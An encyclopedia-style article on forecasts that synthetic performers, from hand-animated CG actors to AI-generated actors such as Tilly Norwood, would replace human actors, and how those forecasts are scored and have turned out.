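# Predictions that synthetic media would replace human performers, and what happened

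## What a synthetic performer is and what counts as replacement

A synthetic performer is a computer-generated figure that its makers present as a performer on screen, on record or online. Laboratories and film studios began making synthetic performers in the 1980s, and technologists, studio executives, journalists and performers have predicted ever since that they would replace human actors, singers and models. Many now exist, and some earn money. Whether they have replaced anyone is harder to settle, because the people who predicted this seldom specified which kind of synthetic performer they meant or what would count as replacement.

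### The kinds of synthetic performer

The oldest kind of synthetic performer is the computer-generated actor, a film character that exists only as a three-dimensional computer model, such as Aki Ross, the scientist at the centre of *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* (2001). The effects company Kleiser-Walczak has held a US trademark on "synthespian", a word for such characters, since the late 1980s, according to the entry *Synthespian* on World Wide Words, a website about English vocabulary.

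A digital replica copies the face, body or voice of an identifiable person, living or dead. In *The Direction of Synthetic Actors in the Film Rendez-Vous a Montreal*, the computer scientists Magnenat-Thalmann and Thalmann (1987) described how they directed synthetic versions of Marilyn Monroe and Humphrey Bogart. A well-known case in music is "Heart on My Sleeve", an April 2023 song with AI imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. Neither artist knew of the song before its release, and it drew over fifteen million views on social media, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

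Synthetic performers also include invented singers, influencers and actors. Hatsune Miku is a Japanese software singer, on sale since 2007 and represented by a cartoon girl. Customers enter a melody and lyrics, and the software sings them using fragments recorded by a voice actress. Lil Miquela, a virtual influencer, is a computer-generated young woman who has posted on Instagram since 2016 and advertises fashion. The newest kind is the AI-generated actor, and the standard example is Tilly Norwood, a photorealistic young woman. CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* reported that the British studio Particle6 unveiled Norwood in 2025 after some 2,000 versions. Although Norwood was already famous, nobody had cast the character in a film by July 2026, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026), and the first film to offer it a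 lead role came from Particle6 itself.

These labels mostly describe where a figure appears and whom it resembles, but for forecasts of replacement it matters more whether a person performs the part. Gollum in the *Lord of the Rings* films is performer-driven because Andy Serkis played the part and the effects team transferred his movements to a computer model. A clip that a video model makes from a typed description, with a voice from a speech model, is performer-free because nobody acted or spoke the part. Older terms did not reflect this difference. World Wide Words, for example, lists Gollum as a synthespian without mentioning Serkis.

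The distinction applies to each performance, so one character can have both performer-free and performer-driven scenes. A scene of Norwood is performer-free if Particle6 generates it from a prompt, including the voice, and performer-driven if the studio lays Norwood's face over footage of an actress. Some productions combine human and synthetic performance in one role. In *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film scheduled for cinemas on 4 December 2026, the pop star Grimes gives a real vocal performance while AI renders the singer's likeness on screen. The film's studio, Fable, expects the format to spread, according to gen-ai.news' *Grimes is going to star in an AI movie* (2026).

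The US actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and the studios define a synthetic performer more narrowly than ordinary usage does. Their contract, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), defines a Synthetic as a figure that gives the clear impression of a natural performer, resembles no identifiable person, has no human voice behind it and fills a role for which the producer has hired nobody. In *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), the union told its members that a live voice is enough to take a figure out of the category. So neither Gollum nor the Grimes character is a Synthetic. The difference between a Synthetic and a replica has little to do with technology. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the union, said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that the two hardly differ in what they can do, but a replica has a person attached who can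 refuse consent and must be paid.

### How the technology changed the need for human performance

Creating a convincing digital human involves two problems, which the computer graphics pioneer and Pixar co-founder Alvy Ray Smith called the model problem and the control problem. The model has to look right in a still frame, and somebody or something has to move it. In *The Reality of Simulated Actors*, Smith (2002) expected faster computers to solve most of the model problem but thought the control problem was "quite difficult".

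When synthetic performers were built by hand, animators controlled them one joint at a time. Magnenat-Thalmann and Thalmann described the usual method in *Motion Control of Synthetic Actors* (1989). To bend an arm, the animator sets the elbow's angle at a few moments, and the software calculates every angle in between along a smooth curve. With inverse kinematics, the animator instead specifies where the hand should end up, and the software calculates the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist. This is manageable for an arm, but a face needs far more controls. Smith counted about 100 for the face of Woody, the cowboy in *Toy Story*, and about 1,000 for a human character in the sequel, and guessed that a believable human might need tens of thousands.

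Setting those controls is a kind of acting. Smith recalled finding the Disney veteran Frank Thomas acting in front of a mirror to work out the movements of a cartoon snake, and noted that Pixar hired animators for their acting ability. A hand-built figure therefore replaced the actor's body on screen with an animator's performance, though an actor usually still did the voice. Discover magazine reported that the cast of *Final Fantasy* took 200 people, four years and $115 million to create.

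Magnenat-Thalmann and Thalmann had expected software to take over this labour. In their future systems, a director would issue a task such as answering the telephone, and AI and robotics techniques would break it down into standing up, finding a path round the furniture, walking, reaching, grasping and speaking. They saw one obstacle in the fact that movement computed from physics alone was too regular, because physics does not account for personality.

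Performance capture gives a digital character its personality by recording an actor. Cameras or sensors record the performer's body and face, and the recording drives the model. *The Actotron* (Matthews and Nairn, 2024) places films such as *The Polar Express* (2004) and *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008) at this stage in its history. Here better technology made the human performer more necessary, which few people forecasting the end of actors had allowed for. Deepfakes, which reached the public from 2017, greatly reduced modelling by hand but still needed a person underneath, because the neural network is trained on pictures of one face and paints that face over another. For the young Luke Skywalker in *The Book of Boba Fett* (2021), the effects team combined deepfakes, computer-generated heads, a body double and Mark Hamill's own performance.

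Generative video and voice models produce a performance without a person acting it out. They train on a very large stock of recordings, pick up the regularities in how people look, move and sound, and produce new footage or speech from a text description or a reference picture. No one has to pose a digital skeleton or enter joint angles. Even a real actor can now be copied without being present. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the 2026 actors' contract covers replicas that a producer makes from a film's own footage without a scan. The models still depend on the human performances in their training recordings, and for that reason the union and the studios agreed in 2023 to keep discussing whether performers should be compensated for training. People also still write the prompts and choose among the takes,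 which is a director's or an editor's work more than an actor's.

### Four meanings of "replacement"

In 2002, Smith advised separating "acting from (the appearance of) actors". Replacement can therefore mean two things. A synthetic performer replaces a performer's appearance when the audience sees a generated face or body instead of a human one. It replaces the performance when no human acts, speaks or sings the part. Performance capture replaces the appearance but not the performance.

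Replacement has two more meanings, both economic. A synthetic performer removes paid work when a producer hires fewer people than it otherwise would have, or hires them for fewer days or less money. It takes audience or revenue when viewers, listeners or advertisers move their time or money from work with human performers to it.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A television company makes a fantasy series about an immortal queen. The queen's face and body are computer-generated, but an actress performs all her scenes in a motion-capture suit. She works for sixty days and earns what she would have earned on camera. Software also generates forty courtiers, whom the company would once have hired extras to play for ten days each. The series does well, and the channel's other dramas keep their viewers.

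The digital queen has replaced the actress's appearance but not her performance, and the actress has lost no pay. The people who would have played the courtiers have lost 400 days of paid work, and no headline mentions them. No audience has moved. A journalist who writes that a digital queen has replaced an actress is correct in one sense, and so is a producer who replies that the lead has lost nothing. Suppose that for the second series the company generates the queen's performance from recordings of the first and pays the actress a licence fee equal to her old wage. The actress would then lose the performance and her sixty days of work, but keep the same income.

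Even the figure of 400 days rests on an assumption. Those days count as lost only if the company would have hired extras without the software. If it could never have afforded them and would have written a smaller court, the loss is zero. Every claim about removed work needs some such guess about what would have happened otherwise, and most published claims leave it out. (The contract definition has the same guess built in, since the producer's duty to notify the union arises when a Synthetic takes the place of a performer whom it would have engaged.)

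Loss of audience is the hardest kind of replacement to trace to a single casting decision. If viewers move from filmed serials to generated ones, producers commission fewer filmed serials the following year. Actors then lose work without ever having competed with a synthetic performer for a part, and the loss is spread among many of them.

### How to score an old forecast

Scoring a forecast requires recording the claim, the date by which it should come true, the resolution criteria (the conditions for judging it true or false) and the outcome.

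Scoring a prediction requires the forecaster's own words, which are often hard to find. For example, Elon University's database of old predictions has an entry for Gordon Bell, a noted computer designer, that reproduces a 1992 magazine article on how more powerful chips would change film-making. The article includes the sentence "Real actors would be computed and placed in real scenes." This is hard to score as a forecast of synthetic performers because it is a journalist's summary of Bell, and the only date in the passage, 2002, refers to the chips. The effects on film-making are only things that "could" happen. "Real actors would be computed" might also refer to copies of stars, to crowds, or to leading roles.

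On the loosest reading, the forecast came true early. *Personal Computer World* wrote in 1998 that many crowd scenes in *Titanic* used synthespians and no extras. But if Bell meant a convincing synthetic human in a lead role alongside live actors, no film had one by 2002. Someone scoring the forecast with hindsight will be tempted to choose whichever reading suits their story. Scorers can guard against this by writing down the criteria before looking at the outcome and, where two readings are both fair, reporting the result under each.

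An early version of the World Wide Words entry *Synthespian*, written when William Gibson's 1996 novel *Idoru* was recent, said that "nobody in the industry doubts realistic electronic actors will come soon". The forecast gave no date, so no particular year could prove it wrong. The later version drops the sentence and reports that film-makers can now render synthespians with considerable realism, citing Gollum, Yoda and Davy Jones, the squid-faced captain of the second *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. The meaning of the claim had changed. The early version was about simulating human actors, with realistic close-ups of faces as the hard part, but none of the three later examples is human, and human actors supplied at least the voice of each.

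Good criteria let people who disagree about everything else agree on whether a prediction came true. An invented example is "By 31 December 2030, at least one of the year's twenty highest-grossing films in the United States will have a leading character who looks human and for whom no person supplied voice or movement." This fixes the date, the list of films and the meaning of replacement, although "leading" might still need a rule about screen time. Smith's forecast, unusually for its period, comes close to this standard. It set a term of twenty years and listed what a film would have to contain.

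Each forecast can then be marked true or false, and if a false one later came true, it helps to record how late. A forecast for 2010 that comes true in 2016 counts as false, with a lag of six years. A forecaster who is consistently six years early needs a different correction from one whose events never happen. If the forecaster gave a probability, the Brier score measures the error as $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 80% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04. The score that matters is the average over many forecasts. Forecasts about performers rarely came with probabilities before the recent expert surveys.

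Matthews and Nairn imagine the "Actotron", an autonomous virtual actor that takes direction and adjusts its performance between takes, and follow an invented director through a day's work with one. Their method, futurecasting, aims to prepare for possible futures rather than make definite predictions. It would therefore be unfair to count the scenario as a failed prediction if no Actotron appears, and equally wrong to count it as a successful one if it does. However, their conclusion encourages readers to treat it as a prediction by presenting the Actotron as the next evolution of virtual actors.

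### Why remembered forecasts mislead

A list of famous predictions about digital actors is a poor sample of the predictions people made. Writers retell expensive failures for decades because they make good stories, while forecasts that came true tend to be forgotten once what they predicted becomes ordinary. World Wide Words, for example, remarks that the synthespian technique "is becoming so common as to be unremarkable".

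The distortion can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people made 100 scorable forecasts and 60 failed, and that later writers repeat half of the failures but only one in ten of the successes. The surviving record would hold 30 failures and 4 successes, a failure rate of 88% instead of the true 60%. Anyone who uses that record as a reference class, the set of past cases from which to judge a new one, will be far too confident that the next forecast will fail. Forecasts collected before the result was known, such as survey answers and dated industry projections, are a better basis, and a failure rate drawn from well-known anecdotes is probably too high.

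The same filter benefits sceptics. Their prediction that audiences will never accept synthetic performers usually fails gradually, as generated figures take over crowds, then minor parts, then whole cheap serials. No single release gives reviewers an occasion to point out the mistake, whereas a poor box-office result can publicly discredit a prediction that synthetic performers will arrive by a certain year.

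## Computer-generated lead actors in film

Most forecasts about synthetic film actors concern leading roles, where producers have been slowest to use them. By the late 1990s filmmakers could fill a battlefield or the deck of a sinking liner with computer-generated extras, but nobody had yet made a digital human who looked convincing in close-up.

### What people predicted between 1987 and 2001

Magnenat-Thalmann and Thalmann made the short film *Rendez-vous in Montreal* (1987), starring computer-generated versions of Monroe and Bogart, more to prove that synthetic actors were possible than to predict their future. In the film, Bogart is bored in the afterlife and persuades Monroe to meet him in a Montreal market hall, where his kiss turns a statue of her into a living woman. The ten people who made the film drew grids on plaster sculptures of the two stars, photographed them from several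 sides and computed the three-dimensional shapes from the photographs. Four years later, Compute! (1991) called the film "positively Stone Age", though the magazine's writer still felt a thrill at seeing the pair together.

Forecasts with dates came from people who sold the technology. In the early 1990s the trade magazine Adweek quoted Steve Glenn, a vice president at the Californian digital production house Simgraphics, as saying of commercials, "We're obviously not going to need to be shooting actors as much." According to the article, believable "vactors", Glenn's word for virtual actors, were achievable "inside of a decade". Gordon Bell, then chief scientist at Stardent, a maker of graphics computers, predicted in 1992 that real actors "would be computed", but he gave a date only for the chips involved.

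Press coverage in the late 1990s was more cautious. The Independent (1997) reported from a film and television conference in Glasgow that highly paid actors "could ultimately find themselves being replaced" by software. The speaker, Robin Baker of Ravensbourne College, said this depended on Hollywood deciding to spend heavily on the idea. Because the prediction was conditional and had no date, no outcome could prove it wrong. In September 1998 Richard Masur, who headed the Screen Actors Guild, the union that later became SAG-AFTRA, told Metroactive that he did not see virtual celebrities "as competing with real actors". He doubted that a computer could reproduce Marlene Dietrich's mixture of strength and vulnerability.

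The Christian Science Monitor's *A star is ... generated* (1999) reported five months later that the guild had expressed concern. It said directors were already generating distant crowds to save on casting, but the software still could not convincingly reproduce hair, facial expressions or the movement of clothes in close-up. The article ended by noting that stars' contracts kept getting more expensive and adding, "who knows?"

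In July 2001, when *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* opened with a computer-generated heroine, famous actors and directors disagreed about digital actors. Tom Hanks told the *New York Times* that they troubled him. "It's coming down, man. It's going to happen," he said, adding that he did not know what actors could do about it. *Hanks Fears Hollywood Stars To Be Replaced By Robots* (9 July 2001) described his worry that studios would choose "more compliant and cheaper electronic characters". Lanthemann (2001), in *Tom Hanks' nightmare is called Aki Ross*, contrasted this with the view of George Lucas, the director of *Star Wars*. "I don't think I would ever use the computer to create a human character," Lucas said, because it did not work and the job needed actors.

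The Irish Examiner's *'Digital actors could replace Hollywood stars', says Hanks* quoted two more directors. Steven Spielberg called the matter "a non-issue". Robert Zemeckis said he had begun scanning every actor in his films and looked forward to "complete digital versions of actors at various stages in their life".

None of the four predicted a date. Hanks did not specify whether he meant faces, performances or jobs. Lucas spoke about his own practice but gave a general reason for it. Later, the company he founded put a digital young Luke Skywalker on television with the original actor's help. Zemeckis came closest to predicting what studios did, which was to make younger and older versions of existing stars.

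### The plan for Aki Ross

Hironobu Sakaguchi, who created the *Final Fantasy* games and directed the film, wanted its digital heroine to have an acting career. In GameSpot's *Final Fantasy*, an interview published shortly before the release, he said "the CG person that played Aki Ross" could take other parts. One idea was a crime film with her as a detective and Gray Edwards, the male lead, as a mafia boss. His designers had spent about a year and a half on her. Early versions looked like a fashion model, so they drew blemishes on her face to make her believable. Sakaguchi did not predict the end of human actors, and thought computer-generated and live-action films could coexist.

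CNN's *"Final Fantasy" Introduces New Breed of Actor* (2001) opened by describing actors who do and say exactly what the director wants. In Backstage's *'Final Fantasy' Changes Performer Role*, the senior animator Roy Sato complained that human actors are bound to their own style, whereas with Aki "I can make her do anything I want". For example, Ming-Na, who voiced Aki, had read one line seriously, and Sato made it sarcastic by moving the character's brow and lips. Backstage concluded that avatars could eventually compete with union members for roles.

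Aki still needed performers. Remington Scott, who directed the film's motion capture, told Time Extension (2024) that actors came in every month for several days to a week and played the scenes on sets built to the scale of the digital ones. Animators then adjusted the faces. Scott recalled that a test scene that had taken an animator about six weeks by hand took a couple of hours with motion capture. Casting Aki in a detective film would have required a voice actress and a motion-capture performer again, so the studio would have saved little beyond a star's fee.

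The film took $11.4 million on its opening weekend in the United States and came fourth, behind *Legally Blonde*, *The Score* and *Cats & Dogs*. It grossed about $85 million worldwide. According to Time Extension, it cost $137 million, against a planned $76 million. Other published figures for the cost range from $115 million in Discover to $142 million in Hill's *25 Years Ago, The Spirits Within Banked On The Wrong Gimmick* (2026). Square, the games company behind the film, dropped its plan to use Aki Ross in further roles, and its film studio, Square Pictures, announced in October 2001 that it would close.

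### Why *The Spirits Within* failed

Writers have blamed the film's loss on its cost, story, marketing and characters' faces. Overspending made the loss much bigger, but the film would have lost money even on its original $76 million budget. Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, so only about $42 million of the $85 million would have reached the film's backers.

There is good support for blaming the story. Hill calls the film generic military science fiction with almost none of the games' trademarks, and says its first-time director apparently kept telling Ming-Na to sound flatter and less emotional. If so, some of Aki's stiffness came from the direction, and better software would not have removed it. The BBC's reviewer complained of clichéd dialogue and thin characters. The American critic Roger Ebert championed the film, but for its images.

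Scott also blames the marketing. He says people at Columbia Pictures, the distributor, asked who was starring in the film and did not know what to do with the answer. The posters showed computer-generated people nobody had seen before, and such people "can't open a movie". Scott is an interested party, but his account points to something the forecasts of 2001 missed. A star's fee pays for both a performance and an audience that already knows the star, so a studio that invents a performer saves the fee but has to find the audience itself.

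The remaining explanation is the characters' faces. An article from Penn State cites the film as evidence that audiences have been slow to accept computer-generated characters, and Computer Graphics World's *Just Pretty Faces?* (2004) acknowledged that digital actors had looked stiff and unnatural whenever they walked, talked and acted. Psychologists have since tested this explanation, known as the uncanny valley, in experiments.

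Three years after his warning, Hanks played five digital characters by performance capture in Zemeckis's *The Polar Express* (2004). The film cost $150 million, according to Penn State, and many reviewers found its characters' eyes lifeless. Yet it has taken more than $300 million worldwide, including later Christmas re-releases. A film could therefore succeed even with expensive characters that did not look quite human. Unlike *The Spirits Within*, *The Polar Express* was also based on a well-loved children's book, came out for Christmas and had Hanks's name on the poster.

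Because all of those differences came at once, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered most. Case histories generally have this limit. A single film can refute a sweeping claim, such as that nobody will pay to watch digital humans. But it is a poor guide to causes, because it comes out once, with one script and one campaign, and nobody can repeat the summer 2001 release with better marketing. Single films are even less useful for estimating rates, because the ones people remember are not a fair sample.

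The two films show that digital leads saved no money in this period. Computer Graphics World described a filmmaker, Scott Billups, who planned to win over Hollywood with digital performers modeled on its most appealing stars.

### Alvy Ray Smith's forecast

In March 2002, less than a year after *The Spirits Within* opened, Alvy Ray Smith wrote the most careful forecast of the period.

Smith predicted that computers would not take over acting, and so would not replace actors, "in any known way in any known timeframe". His reason was that there was no successful theory of consciousness. He argued that acting depends on emotion, that emotion is tied to consciousness, and that nobody can simulate consciousness without understanding it.

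The prediction about appearance was that within about twenty years, by 2022, film-makers would produce the first completely digital "live-action" picture with fully realised human beings. To fulfil it, a feature film would need a computer-generated figure that completely replaced the appearance of a lead actor, with screen time, dialogue, and numbers of close-ups and medium shots comparable to a normal lead's. At least one accomplished human actor, a member of the Screen Actors Guild, would "drive" the figure, including its voice.

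Smith based his twenty-year estimate on experience. He and his colleagues had set out in about 1974 to make a fully digital feature, and finished *Toy Story* some twenty years later, far later than they had first guessed. He also checked the figure against the growth of computing power. He estimated that a convincing human would need 10,000 times more computation than a film budget could then buy. If computers become ten times better every five years, they improve by that factor in twenty years ($10^{20/5} = 10^4$). Some of his colleagues thought him too cautious.

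He was blunter in an interview with the news agency UPI that February, saying the end of acting was "not going to happen in our lifetime unless there's a sudden and surprising breakthrough". He said digital figures would keep improving, "but there will always be an actor driving the screen representation". He guessed that a convincing digital human might need hundreds of thousands or even millions of controls, rather than the tens of thousands in his essay, and might take so much labour that "it'll be cheaper just to hire the actors". He advised actors to find out who would own their digital likeness.

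### How Smith's forecast scored

Four films are useful for judging the part about appearance.

| Film | Computer-generated share of a human-looking lead | Who drove the figure | Did it pass for live action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beowulf* (2007) | The whole role | Ray Winstone | No, it looked animated |
| *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008) | The head, for roughly the first hour | Brad Pitt | Yes |
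| *Gemini Man* (2019) | One of two leading roles | Will Smith | Mostly |
| *Sanxingdui: Future Past* (2026) | The whole role | Nobody | Doubtful |

Of the films released before the deadline, *Gemini Man* is the strongest candidate for one with a computer-generated lead. Will Smith plays an ageing assassin hunted by Junior, his 23-year-old clone, who speaks, fights and cries in close-up. The effects company Weta Digital built Junior as a complete digital human rather than smoothing the wrinkles out of footage of Smith. On set, Smith played the older man opposite a stand-in. He then performed Junior's part while cameras captured his face and body, and animators transferred that performance to the digital figure.

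On a generous reading, Alvy Ray Smith's forecast came true three years early, in 2019, when an accomplished union actor of the kind he had described drove the digital character Junior in *Gemini Man*. On a stricter reading, the forecast was false when it fell due. It was for a completely digital picture, but the real Will Smith carries much of the film, and most of what surrounds Junior is ordinary photography. None of the well-known candidates released by the end of 2022 combined a complete digital human lead with a live-action look. Either way, it was a good forecast, because it got the method right and missed the date by a few years at most, at a time when others expected a digital star at any moment or never.

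Smith's statement that an actor would always drive the computer-generated figure also seemed correct for about two decades, as Gollum, Benjamin Button and Junior all had actors behind them. Generative video has since proved it false. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a science fiction thriller from the Chinese company Bona Film Group, opened in October 2026 with actors, voices and backdrops all generated by AI, according to *China's first AI film hits cinemas, but ticket sales lag* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Chinese studios also release very large numbers of phone serials without human performers.

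Smith's position can be defended in two ways. His written claim covered only "known" ways, and in 2002 nobody knew of one. He also made an explicit exception for a surprising breakthrough, and one came. But he meant that a particular actor would drive a particular figure, and no actor decides how a generated character reacts in a given scene, so he isn't vindicated by the fact that the models learned from recordings of actors. Bad acting in generated performances would not support him either, because his claim was about how films would be made, and many human performances are bad too.

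The two parts of Smith's forecast probably fared differently because he reasoned differently about each. He based his prediction about appearance on a decades-long trend in computing power, and his prediction about acting on the argument that a machine could not do what nobody could explain. Engineers did not need the explanation, because a model can learn how people look and sound when they grieve without anyone writing down a theory of grief. Smith came close to seeing this when he wrote that he hoped to be surprised by methods that bypass "the old notions of building a model", and said he had seen prototypes.

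His remark about cost has aged similarly. Hiring actors was cheaper when *The Spirits Within* and *The Polar Express* were made, but by 2026 AI-generated serials could be made for as little as $3,000 (Ganglani, 2026, *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*).

### Tilly Norwood

Eline van der Velden, the Dutch founder of Particle6, revived Sakaguchi's idea of a digital actress with a career when she introduced Tilly Norwood, a character made without motion capture. She said in 2025 that she wanted Norwood to become the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman. That September she presented the character to the film industry in Zurich and said that talent agents were interested.

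SAG-AFTRA replied within days that Norwood was not an actor but a character generated by a program trained on the work of countless performers without permission or pay. The union added that Norwood had no life experience to draw on and that, from what it had seen, audiences were not interested in computer-generated content cut off from human experience. Van der Velden had already responded to the wider backlash by saying that Norwood was a creative work, not a replacement for a human being.

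Ticket sales cannot settle the union's argument about training and pay, which is about fairness. Its remark about audiences can be tested, and it has held up poorly as a general statement. The New Indian Express reported that AI-generated short dramas drew more than 200 billion views on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in September 2026. But there is no evidence yet from Norwood on whether audiences want to see a generated lead in a full-length film.

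Van der Velden has since changed her position. In September 2026 she said that the character had received a huge number of offers over the past year, and that Particle6 had refused every role in a traditional film because "that is not what she was made for", according to Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026), a Dutch report that cites the trade site Deadline. She named no film, so nobody outside the company can check the offers. A character kept out of traditional films is not on the way to becoming the next Scarlett Johansson, so the 2025 forecast has failed so far, and it is hard to see what would count as failure under the 2026 position.

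Particle6 announced Tilly Norwood's first feature, *Misaligned*, on 6 July 2026 and said that development had just begun (Stein, 2026, *AI-Generated Tilly Norwood to Make History in Feature Film Debut 'Misaligned'*). The film is a comedy-drama set in the "Tillyverse", a digital world in the cloud, where a rogue bot from the dark web persuades Norwood to drop her guardrails and develop desires. WSB-TV described it as a hybrid of human and AI work (*AI 'actress,' Tilly Norwood, cast in film 'Misaligned'*, 2026). The announcement drew widespread backlash from the industry (Morales, 2026, *AI actor Tilly Norwood will debut in feature film Misaligned*). The film had not come out by early December.

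Van der Velden also says that Norwood creates jobs. This is probably true in the sense that people work on the character and will work on the film, but whether the total number of jobs goes up depends on what those people, and the money, would otherwise have been doing. *Misaligned* is a weak test of whether Norwood takes work from actresses, because its heroine is an AI who knows that she has no body and no childhood, and it is difficult to point to an actress who lost that part. A stronger test would be a generated lead in a story that any actress could have played, such as Sakaguchi's detective film. The jobs also differ in kind, since a production with a generated lead hires writers, editors and people who generate images, but not an actor for that role.

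Sceptics have made forecasts about Norwood too. Hill predicts that the character will "flame out" because nobody wants to watch a romantic comedy with a "dead-eyed automaton", and compares Norwood with Aki Ross. The comparison fits the publicity very well but the economics less well, because Square had to spend four years and more than $100 million to find out whether audiences wanted Aki, and a generated film costs a small fraction of that. Hill's prediction has no date either. A testable version might be that *Misaligned* will not earn back its cost within a year of its release.

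### AI-generated features in cinemas

*Sanxingdui: Future Past* is the first feature film without human performers to have box-office figures good enough to analyse. In the 100-minute film, an archaeologist must save a future world from enslavement by AI. The New Indian Express reported that nearly 100 people worked on it for more than two years and that it cost more than 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million. The director, Yue Ming, worked with the Chinese AI company Shengshu and used its video model, Vidu. The team assembled the film from a large number of generated clips, according to TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026).

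Cinemas scheduled more than 10,000 screenings for the opening day, 23 October. Advance sales that morning were 80,000 yuan, or 8 yuan per screening, when the cheapest ticket cost 20. Ganglani reports takings of about $180,000 up to the first Monday. TechSpot reports a total of about 1.8 million yuan ($270,000) after three weeks and production costs in the tens of millions of yuan. Even on the lower cost figure, the film took in less than a fifth of that, before cinemas deducted their share.

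The ticketing platform Maoyan's forecast was also wrong, but it was too low. Maoyan had predicted total takings below 150,000 yuan, and the film took about twelve times as much, though it was still a flop.

Explanations for the flop resemble those for *The Spirits Within*. TechSpot blames a disjointed story that resulted from stitching separate clips together. A woman at a preview said she would not have paid for a film of that quality, but would consider it if AI could match *Avatar*. Michael Berry, a University of California professor, suggests that Chinese audiences treat generated video as cheap entertainment for the phone and expect more when they buy a cinema ticket. The market was also poor, with Chinese box-office revenue down 30% in the first ten months of the year. One film is not enough evidence to separate these causes. However, Berry's explanation accounts for the 200 billion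 views, while the idea that viewers simply dislike synthetic performers does not.

Stanley Rosen, who studies Chinese film at the University of Southern California, told Ganglani that the loss would make others more cautious. It may do so for a while, but the sums at stake are much smaller than in 2001. If cinemas keep half the takings, *The Spirits Within* lost about $95 million before marketing and *Sanxingdui* about $1.4 million, a nearly seventyfold difference. If *Sanxingdui* cost tens of millions of yuan, the difference is smaller but still more than tenfold. One expensive failure was enough to close Square Pictures. Producers can now afford to keep trying, so a single flop is much weaker evidence about the next ten years than it used to be.

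Publicity also distorts the record. When a film sold as "the first AI movie" fails, coverage focuses on its synthetic performers, while other films use AI quietly. Ganglani reports that Ben Affleck, who directed the Netflix thriller *Animals*, released in October 2026, admitted using AI "for lots of things" in it but was reluctant to say which, so viewers could not count any synthetic performers among them.

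The American counterpart to *Sanxingdui* is *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film that uses the voice and likeness of the singer Grimes. It opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. Its publicity called it the first AI-generated film to reach cinemas, but that could be true only of the United States, since *Sanxingdui* had opened six weeks earlier. About 31 people made it, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), and generative AI produced every image. The film is a series of vignettes set on a dying Earth, including a fight to the death between a man and a mollusc. The Academy ruled it ineligible for the animated feature Oscar, but its producer, Edward Saatchi, is still pitching it to cinemas as animation. That puts it outside Alvy Ray Smith's test, which required a film that passes for live action.

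The first reviews of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* were mixed, according to Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, and there are no box office figures yet to compare with those of *Sanxingdui*. The figures will be hard to interpret when they come, because any success will be partly due to the fame of real people. The director, Zack London, already has a following for the AI videos on his YouTube channel, Gossip Goblin, as Cheng (2026) explains in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, and Grimes brings her fans. Scott complained that the posters for *The Spirits Within* were full of strangers, a problem the producers of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* have avoided by relying on that fame.

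## Digital copies of real performers

Since the 1980s, forecasters have expected producers to make digital copies of stars who were too old, too expensive or dead. They expected this to exploit existing fame on a much larger scale than *Gods Don't Give Gifts* did, and to leave fewer parts for new performers.

### Marilyn Monroe, Marlene Dietrich and Bruce Lee

In 1987, the magazine *Omni* asked six directors what they might want to film in 2001, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Resurrecting the Dead With Computer Graphics*. Susan Seidelman imagined *Yankee Doodle Sweetheart*, with Robert De Niro and Debra Winger opposite computer-generated versions of Marilyn Monroe and a young James Stewart. Nobody had made anything like it by 2001, though two separate digital Monroes existed.

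Digicon Media of Beverly Hills developed the better-known copy, Virtual Marilyn, in 1995. It sang "Love Me, Love Me" in a Japanese music video, and in 1996 Nobuyuki Idei of Sony showed it to the company's distributors as the "Digital Dream of the Future". In 1997 it was presenting an online show about pop culture. A live performer controlled the figure using motion capture by Simgraphics, whose vice president had predicted that commercials would soon need fewer actors. The makers filmed an hour-long pilot and concluded that the technology was not good enough. In 2014 the character's owner sued Marilyn Monroe's estate, arguing that the rights to her persona had ended when she died in 1962.

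The film-maker Scott Billups built the other digital Monroe. Kane (1997), in *The return of (Virtual) Marilyn*, repeated Billups's story that Marlon Brando watched it for a long time and said it was her. Kane also quoted Mike Boudry, whose Computer Film Company had won two Oscars, as saying that "in five years' time, you will be getting virtual actors". Those five years ended in 2002. Aki Ross had appeared in 2001, so Boudry was arguably right about invented characters, but he was wrong if he meant the revived stars that much of the article was about.

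Marlene Dietrich's grandson, Peter Riva, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Old Actors Never Die; They Just Get Digitized* (1999), "Within the next 10 years, she will be fully brought back to life." Riva had licensed her image to Virtual Celebrity Productions, which planned a realistic digital Dietrich for films, television and commercials. Even if the plan had worked, it would still have needed a live actor to play her on set, whom animators would then have replaced with the digital Dietrich.

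No film with a digital Dietrich in the lead had come out by August 2009. She did return in a Dior perfume advertisement, alongside Monroe, Grace Kelly and the living Charlize Theron, according to Digital Trends. The journalist Stentz had predicted roughly this in *So Real They're Virtual* (1998), writing that virtual celebrities would for the foreseeable future mostly sell products and make cameo appearances, because young cinema-goers had little interest in stars of the black-and-white era. A later use of Monroe's likeness also fits that forecast. In March 2024 two companies introduced "Digital Marilyn", a character that converses with people in her style, according to Inquirer's *Marilyn Monroe brought to life with AI*.

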